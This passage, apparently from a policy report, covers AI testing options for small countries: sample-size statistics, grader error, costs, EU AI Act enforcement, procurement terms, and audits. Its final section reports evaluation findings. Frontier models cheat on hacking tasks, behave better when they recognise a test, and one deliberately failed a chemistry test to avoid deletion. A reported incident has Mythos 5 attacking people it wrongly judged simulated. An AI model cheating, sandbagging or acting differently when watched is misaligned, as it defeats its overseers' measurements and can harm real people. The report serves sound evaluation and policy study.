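The true rate could differ from 2 per cent because another 300 questions would have given a slightly different count. The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

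(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of questions (300), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The result is about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. If patients ask the assistant 1,000 questions a day, the ministry should expect between 9 and 43 dangerous answers daily.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which would give 0.4 to 3.6 per cent here. It works badly for rare events. If the clinicians had found no dangerous answers, the formula would have given a margin of error of zero, even though 300 questions cannot prove that the assistant never fails.

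Even a perfect score on 300 questions is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the assistant would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing all 300 questions, and testers usually rule out rates that make the result less likely than that. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, it would pass all 300 about three times in four. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent in the same way, the team would need about 3,000 questions without a failure. As a rough rule, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score is three divided by the number of questions.

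Comparing products also takes more questions than people tend to expect. If one assistant fails 2 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, the team would need to ask each one about 2,300 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they differ.

### What an automated grader does to the result

Marking 3,000 answers by hand takes a long time, so the team might use an automated grader. Suppose the grader catches 80 per cent of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones. That sounds accurate. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, this is what happens on average:

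| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Good | 2,940 | 59 | 2,881 |
| Total | 3,000 | 107 | 2,893 |

The grader flags 107 answers, so the failure rate appears to be about 3.6 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. More than half of the flags (59) are false alarms, because good answers are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the dangerous ones. The grader would flag 2 per cent of answers even from a perfect assistant.

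If the team knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the total by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged rate, then dividing by the difference between the grader's catch rate and its false alarm rate. In this case, (3.56 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) gives 0.02, or 2 per cent, which is the right answer. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. With the same 107 flags, the true rate would be only 0.7 per cent if the false alarm rate were 3 per cent, and 3.2 per cent if it were 1 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the team would have to check the grader against clinicians on well over a thousand good answers.

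It is usually better for the clinicians to read all the flagged answers themselves. That removes the false alarms, but the 12 dangerous answers that the grader missed remain among 2,893 others. A random sample of 300 unflagged answers would contain only about one of them. The sample can show whether the grader is missing many failures, but it cannot give a precise count.

### What the exercise would cost

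Running the model costs almost nothing. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's December 2026 tests cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, 300 questions would cost less than $2 if each question and answer takes 2,000 tokens. Short questions may cost several times more per token than long agent runs, which get discounts for text the model processes more than once, but the total would still be small.

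People cost much more. The table assumes that a clinician costs $50 an hour, that writing and checking a question takes 15 minutes, and that two clinicians each take five minutes to mark an answer.

| | 300 questions, all marked by hand | 3,000 questions, all marked by hand | 3,000 questions, automated grader first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | $3,750 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Model and grader | $1 | $14 | $28 |
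| Clinicians' marking | $2,500 | $25,000 | $3,400 |
| Total | About $6,250 | About $62,500 | About $40,900 |

In the last column, the clinicians mark the 107 flagged answers and a sample of 300 others. Using the grader saves more than $20,000 but makes the result less certain. The team could reduce the largest cost by using real questions from a telephone helpline, with names removed, instead of writing new ones.

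The ministry can reuse the questions when the supplier changes the model. It should not give them to the supplier, who could fix those particular answers and leave similar faults in place. If the supplier learns which six questions the product got wrong, the team needs new ones to find out whether it has improved.

At these prices, a ministry without a testing team could hire a university to run the test once. A permanent team becomes worthwhile when several ministries are buying AI products and each product changes several times a year.

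### What stays out of reach

A small team will usually first see a closed model when customers do, which is too late to get a fault fixed before release. Developers decide who gets earlier access, and this is a bigger obstacle than money. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories, but not whether they include access to unreleased models.

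An ordinary customer also cannot carry out white-box tests of a closed model, but the team can practise such tests on an open-weight model. The experience would help the team judge another institute's report, though what it finds inside one model may not be true of another.

Classified knowledge about threats is also hard to get. The Australian institute can get access to it by working with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. A country with a weaker intelligence service might have only its own cyber agency's records of past attacks. Testing AI models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is a poor choice for a team this small in any country, because it requires rare specialists and questions that would be dangerous if they leaked.

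### The danger of false comfort

A weak institute could leave a country worse off than having none if ministers and the public assume that someone has checked the AI they use. Australians could have made that mistake. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that the government said the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian laws. But the ministerial papers describe a body with no statutory powers that is "not a compliance or enforcement body". According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the government has since proposed a regulator, after an AI agent accessed a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

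Tests can also mislead. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* quotes three researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argued in 2024 that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. If a team tested the clinic assistant in March and the product has changed since, the results might therefore no longer hold in June.

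A small team is also less likely than AISI to bring out a model's full abilities. If the team shows that a model can break into a network, that is strong evidence, but if it fails to show this, a more skilled team might still succeed. Similarly, safeguards that resist two people for an afternoon may fail against a determined criminal after a week. A national team should therefore treat its own reassuring results on dangerous capabilities as weak evidence and rely on AISI's results where they exist. Its results are more reliable for ordinary failures like those of the clinic assistant, because it can test the actual product on typical questions.

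A ministry without testers can also be falsely reassured, since it has only the supplier's word. But a government institute lends its authority to the result, so how it reports that result matters a great deal. In the example, the team could write that 6 of 300 typical questions received a dangerous answer, that the true rate probably lies between 0.9 and 4.3 per cent, and that it did not test long conversations, deliberate attacks or any other language. It would also state which version it tested and the date after which the result should no longer be relied on.

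The objection is harder to answer when a government gives a team of five a mandate to cover everything. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* reports that Kate Conroy, who heads the Australian institute, plans to deal with both immediate harms and frontier risks, and asks whether the budget is enough. A smaller country could avoid the problem by giving its team a short public list of what to test, such as the AI products its hospitals and tax office use, and stating that nobody in the country tests the rest.

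## The case for relying on law, purchasing contracts and private auditors

A small national team can test the product its ministry wants to buy, but the developer knows far more about the underlying model. Supporters of a fourth view conclude that a state need not test models itself if it can make developers and suppliers produce evidence and have independent firms check that evidence. Governments already treat banks this way. The law requires each bank to publish accounts and have an outside firm examine them, so the finance ministry does not go through the books itself.

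This approach depends on how much power the state has over the company. The EU has a good deal, at least on paper, and any government has some over companies that want to sell to it. A small country has almost none over a developer in California that is not trying to sell to it.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious, large-scale harm. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must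 assess the risks, test the models (including by attacking them as a criminal might), and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers.

These duties began in August 2025, but Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

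The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Britain's AISI, by contrast, depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

Even so, the Act leaves most of the testing to the developer and does not require an outside tester. The detailed instructions are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, which means estimating how a model could cause harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Engineers at a nuclear plant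 can list the ways a pump might fail and estimate the odds of each, but nobody can write such a list for a model that millions of people use for different purposes. A developer could therefore submit a long and sincere report whose main estimates are little better than guesses.

The AI Office needs staff who can recognise such a report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AISI, which does not regulate companies, has over 100 technical staff. The office is buying in some expertise. METR, the non-profit evaluator that AISI approached about reviewing AISI's own accident, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

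### What an EU member without an institute gains

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, while national authorities deal with other AI systems in their own countries. Ireland is therefore protected by a regulator that can inspect an OpenAI model and order OpenAI to fix it, but the Irish authorities remain responsible for an assistant that a Dublin hospital builds with that model.

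The Act connects the two levels. Under Article 75, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system (the class that includes many medical and recruitment tools) because it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Developers must also give companies that build on their models a description of what the models can and cannot do. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems themselves to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. These powers also do not oblige the AI Office to test a model before a ministry buys it.

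The Commission's first big case has moved slowly. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of tests and hacked other organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats this as the first trial of the Commission's new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into both companies by mid-October. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, because some thought its exemption for research covered such tests. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. After four months, the Commission had obtained answers from two American developers, which a small country would have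 struggled to do, but a ministry still had no findings to help it decide whether to keep using their products.

Countries outside the EU may also benefit, but people disagree about how. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that companies will sell the same model everywhere but supply the full European documents only in Europe, because paperwork is easy to vary by market. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise, so European demands should improve the product for everyone. Both could be right, in which case Zambia would get the safer model without the documents that show how safe it is.

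### Twenty jurisdictions that build no frontier models

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in 20 jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no company training frontier models. These include Britain, Japan, the EU itself, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where a completed search had found nothing. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped extract about four-fifths of the records. The researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

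The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22 per cent) are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

Rules on evaluation are weaker still. Of 136 provisions, 6 are binding, and only 2 of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the paper's own count includes the Korean article. The safest conclusion is that the EU has such a duty, Korea may have one, and no other jurisdiction in the sample does.

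The figures describe written law, and the researchers could not observe whether companies obey it. They left out defence and national security. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the world. Their categories are partly based on the AI Act, which helps explain why EU law looks so complete.

Seven of the 20 are not on any of the usual lists of countries with an institute: Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Most of them cannot yet rely on law instead. Bills in Chile and Nigeria would place strict duties on developers, but neither has passed, and two Chilean experts expected Chile's to go no further in its present form. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan have no rule on evaluating general-purpose AI, while the Emirates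 have fifteen provisions, mostly in guidance.

Countries that do have a testing body have rarely given it any power. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with one, including a Swiss body that other lists leave out. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. They sort governments into four groups:

| Approach | Examples | Who does the testing | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
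| Legal duty on the developer | EU | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | Orders, market restrictions and fines |
| Testing by the state | United Kingdom, Canada, Japan | A government body, with the developer's agreement | Advice to the developer and to ministers |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Anyone who wants to use them | Nothing binding |
| Powers that an authority already had | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Agencies, suppliers or supervised companies | Whatever the existing authority can impose |

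Across all four groups, 90 of the 136 provisions on evaluation let an organisation assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent tester. Most provisions name a kind of test, such as safety testing, without stating what result counts as a pass. A supplier could therefore comply with such a rule even if its product did badly in the test.

### Using the powers a country already has

The last approach in the table would be the easiest for a country without an institute to copy, because it needs no new law or agency. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, issued guidance in 2026 that asks banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year. A bank that ignores this guidance risks its licence. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, an expert told Schwab and colleagues,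 but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

These powers cover only organisations that a regulator already supervises. A central bank can question a bank about its chatbot, but not the American company that trained the model. Reporting duties have a similar gap because they were written for older kinds of harm. A duty to report data breaches and outages does not apply if a hospital's AI assistant gives dangerous advice for a week without leaking data or going offline.

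### What a purchasing contract can require

A ministry can fill some of these gaps when it buys AI, and Japan's government has started to do so. In June 2026 it published the second version of a guideline on how its ministries should buy and use generative AI. The guideline gives officials check sheets with testing requirements for suppliers. It calls for checks before a system goes into use and after any major model update, and it requires suppliers to report incidents to the ministry. The guideline is not a law and affects only companies that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people who receive a ministry's guidance take it to mean "obey".

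A health ministry that wanted to buy the clinic assistant from the earlier example could go further than Japan and ask for these terms:

| Term | What the supplier would promise | Why the ministry needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Results for the exact version on offer, with the number of questions, the failures and the filters in use | Results for another version may not apply |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of any change to the model, filters or instructions, with the old version available meanwhile | The ministry can repeat its 300 questions before patients see the new version |
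| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours of discovering a security breach or a pattern of dangerous answers, even if nobody came to harm | A near miss in one hospital can warn the others |
| Audit rights | Access to logs and records for an auditor whom the ministry chooses | The supplier's own account may leave things out |
| Exit plan | Return of the ministry's data in a usable form, and help with moving to another product | The service may end at short notice |

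The 30 days are only an illustration. The 72 hours match the deadline in a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Near misses belong in the contract because the law seldom covers them. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses, though they were looking for rules about actual harm and could have missed such a duty.

Foreign customers had reason to want an exit plan in 2026. The policy researcher Anton Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the US government used its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which effectively cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in the rest of the world. No supplier can promise to defy its own government, so the most a contract could provide in such a case is compensation. To keep the service running, the ministry needs a replacement that it has already tested. It has already written its 300 questions,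 so testing a second product on them would cost about $2,500 at the rates assumed earlier, nearly all of it for the clinicians' time. The safest replacement would be an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines, because nobody abroad could switch it off.

Small buyers will struggle to get all five terms. A ministry may have to accept the developer's standard contract, or it may buy from a local reseller that learns about model changes when the ministry does. The ministry can give extra credit in the tender to suppliers that offer better terms, or buy together with its neighbours. Larger buyers can also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of frontier developers when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require these developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which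 would give insurers a reason to ask for evidence too.

### What private evaluators test

A supplier's test report is more convincing if someone else has checked it. Several private and non-profit organisations already test frontier models before release. METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own, and studies whether agents could escape human control. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception, for instance by creating situations where a model could reach its goal by misleading the people in charge. Irregular, whose findings on GPT-6 Astra came up earlier, specialises in hacking.

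These organisations have no more legal power than AISI. They work under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators report that their access varies and often lasts days rather than weeks. That may be enough time to find obvious dangers, but AISI's deepest assessments take several weeks.

A reader also has to know whether the evaluators could work freely. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access to the system and openness about its work. An evaluation could meet all of these conditions and still use poor questions. But officials without technical training can use them to ask, about any test report, who paid for the test, what the testers could see and use, and whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing the result.

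Like AISI, the evaluators mostly study dangers that would concern every country, and they have little reason to test a medicines chatbot in Hausa unless somebody pays them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a larger industry that would do such work. They propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that check AI systems for the British government, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. If Britain did this, other governments could hire certified firms without judging their competence from scratch.

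### How much an audit can establish

An audit covers more than a test of the model. Suppose a developer claims that it watches all customer accounts for attempts to make weapons. Testing the model cannot confirm this. An auditor would have to inspect the monitoring system, look at its records and talk to the people who run it.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of this kind for all frontier developers. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can trust the conclusions:

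| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Equal to the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Looks at the company more broadly, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Examines systems, processes and risks across the company, and takes less on trust | Not yet possible |
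| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet possible |

A ministry that sees "independently audited" in a sales brochure should therefore ask which assurance level the audit met. An AAL-1 audit might well miss a serious problem that the company hid. The audit's date matters as much, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

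Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public might get a summary. A foreign ministry would see only what was made public, as with AISI's reports, unless its contract entitled it to a confidential copy.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, as part of voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are ready. The arrangement could still produce the first regular audits of frontier developers, and other countries would benefit if they could read them.

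### Who pays the auditor

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, the United States set up a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

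They also recommend that auditors disclose all financial ties to the companies they examine. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They treat finding other ways to pay auditors as urgent. Some of the proposal's contributors have an interest in its success, since they come from METR, Apollo Research and a company that insures AI risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of up to $276 billion by 2030 for the world market in AI assurance, which includes audits and testing.

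METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations and taking no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, so they can still put pressure on it. A regulator can pay the auditor instead, as the AI Office pays METR for advice.

The buyer can also pay for an audit. A ministry that hires its own auditor for the clinic assistant chooses the questions and owns the results, and would pay about $6,250 if the work resembles the 300-question test described earlier. An audit of the developer itself would cost far more and require the developer's consent, so a single ministry would have little power to order one. Several governments could share the cost and make the audit a condition of buying, if their combined purchases were large enough to matter to the developer.

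### Leicht's objection and the reply

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that countries without frontier developers should spend their energy on controlling foreign ones. The main example is the EU's AI Act, parts of which the EU has delayed several times. Leicht expects any rule that seriously hurts an American developer to fail, because the company can ask the US government to threaten retaliation. Europe shaped how foreign companies handle personal data when few politicians were paying attention, but AI now gets widespread attention. Leicht also thinks the Act's transparency rules add little to what California already requires.

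Leicht thinks these countries should instead work on what happens within their borders by preparing for criminals with AI tools, protecting people whose work AI takes over, and securing reliable access to the best models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that such countries can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ball also contributed to the auditing proposal, so a person can hold this view and still want audits.

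Leicht accepts purchasing conditions about evidence, which treat all suppliers alike, but opposes rules that favour domestic products, since they would leave a country with worse AI than its competitors. Leicht is still open to some home-grown models, and in an interview that Reed summarises, suggests that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. A health ministry in Lusaka could not afford a programme that costs $125 billion a year.

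Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the countries they studied have already done what Leicht recommends. These countries' rules mainly cover how people use AI in public offices, banks and online platforms, and barely apply to the companies that build the models. The researchers think this may be a sensible choice rather than a failure to copy the EU. They add that a country could attach consequences to its own institute's findings without waiting for an international agreement.

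The reply also supports much of Leicht's case, since it shows how few countries have even tried to bind a developer. It is not yet clear whether the EU can do it. If the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic and makes them change how they contain their agents, Leicht's prediction will look too pessimistic. If it drops the matter under American pressure, a small country will have even less reason to try.

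The objection is much weaker against purchasing contracts. A ministry that asks for test results and notice of changes is not trying to steer anyone's research, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. But a contract binds only the supplier, so the government still needs another way to find out what criminals could do with other companies' models.

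## Whether the tests measure real capability and behaviour

All four views depend on somebody's tests being valid, meaning that they measure what the testers think they measure. A government that relies on AISI inherits AISI's errors, and one that runs its own tests or hires an auditor faces the same problems, usually with less experience. Repeating a test reduces errors due to chance, but not those that arise when the testers give the model too little computing power, the model cheats, the model recognises the test, or the task is unlike real life. These errors bias results in different directions, so it helps to know which one to suspect.

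### Too little computing power

An AI agent works on a task until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit set by the testers, usually a number of tokens. Until late 2025 a low limit made little difference, because agents tended to lose track of long tasks and got stuck anyway. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

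The newer models made better use of the extra token budget than the older ones. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. At that rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

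At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000, and perhaps $250,000 at the higher limit if the cost rose in proportion to the limit. An institute can pay that for an important model, but a team of five probably cannot.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that worry governments most.

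The effect is large when AISI expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. Here, this is the length of hacking task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Token limit per task | One recent model | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 50 million | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

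The 14-hour figure is a loose estimate. In May the longest task in the set took a person 12 hours, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time. Tasks that are too easy lead to underestimates of ability, as does a low token limit. Progress also looks faster with a higher limit. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, the limit AISI used to estimate its 4.7-month doubling time.

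HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, was an exception, because every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where it gets no feedback. A ministry reading a report on hacking has to allow for this source of error, but one testing a clinic assistant with 300 questions can probably ignore it.

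Irregular suggests that testers could also report the cost per success. If each attempt costs $10 and a model succeeds once in ten attempts, a success costs $100. A criminal might be willing to pay that to break into a company, so a 10 per cent success rate may be less reassuring than it sounds.

### Cheating

A model that cheats can get a score that overstates its capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's hacking tasks, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by attacking a particular target, so looking up the solution online counts as cheating.

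AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in the records of five models, none of which had instructions to cheat. All five tried it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 attempts per model:

| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
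| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could explain the differences between adjacent rows in this table, but is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The true cheating rates may be higher, because the monitor misses some cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which fail. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of the institute's knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported. Cheating has therefore probably not raised AISI's scores by much. A less careful tester could be badly misled, recording a score of 60 for a model that solved 50 of 100 tasks properly and passed another 10 by cheating.

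Throwing out every run in which the model cheated can understate its capability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. In the worst case, there is no usable result. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking a model about its cheating afterwards does not help much. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. A supplier that vouches for a model based on the model's statements about itself is therefore offering very weak evidence.

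Badly designed tasks can make cheating worse. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Faulty instructions also contributed to the more serious incident later that month.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models may behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher on the forum LessWrong, who gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a couple of days'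 work on a single task, with the wording most likely to show an effect, and the researcher calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests that are obvious to the model could miss four-fifths of the cheating.

Models now commonly recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's findings.

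The model can wonder about a test and then carry on as before, so the 96 per cent figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic came closer to measuring this when it examined the model's internal workings during its own behaviour tests. It scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, which is the post's main complaint. The model might have become more careful, or more reckless because it thought nobody could get hurt.

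Testers cannot find every case of test awareness by reading transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized", so a transcript in which the model never mentions a test does not prove that it believed the situation was real.

This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said evaluation awareness was an important limitation of its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators re-examined the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of the test. The difference matters to a hospital because improvements from training should carry over to its wards,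 but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is also dangerous.

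A model that knows it is being tested can also lower its capability score by failing on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note stating that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. The experiment shows that a low score on a dangerous subject does not necessarily mean low ability, although few real tests threaten models with deletion.

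### From a test score to the real world

A model may do much better in a test than in use, even if it performs at its full ability and stays within the test's rules. Researchers have measured both in biology. The best models far outscored people with doctorates on AISI's biology questions, which suggests that a beginner with such a model could do dangerous laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without their safety filters, and the judges did not know which group each sample came from.

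| | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecast for completing the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but this does not show that AI gave no help. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for those tasks is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40 per cent, with a plausible range from a quarter lower to 2.6 times as high. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the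 22 steps they tracked.

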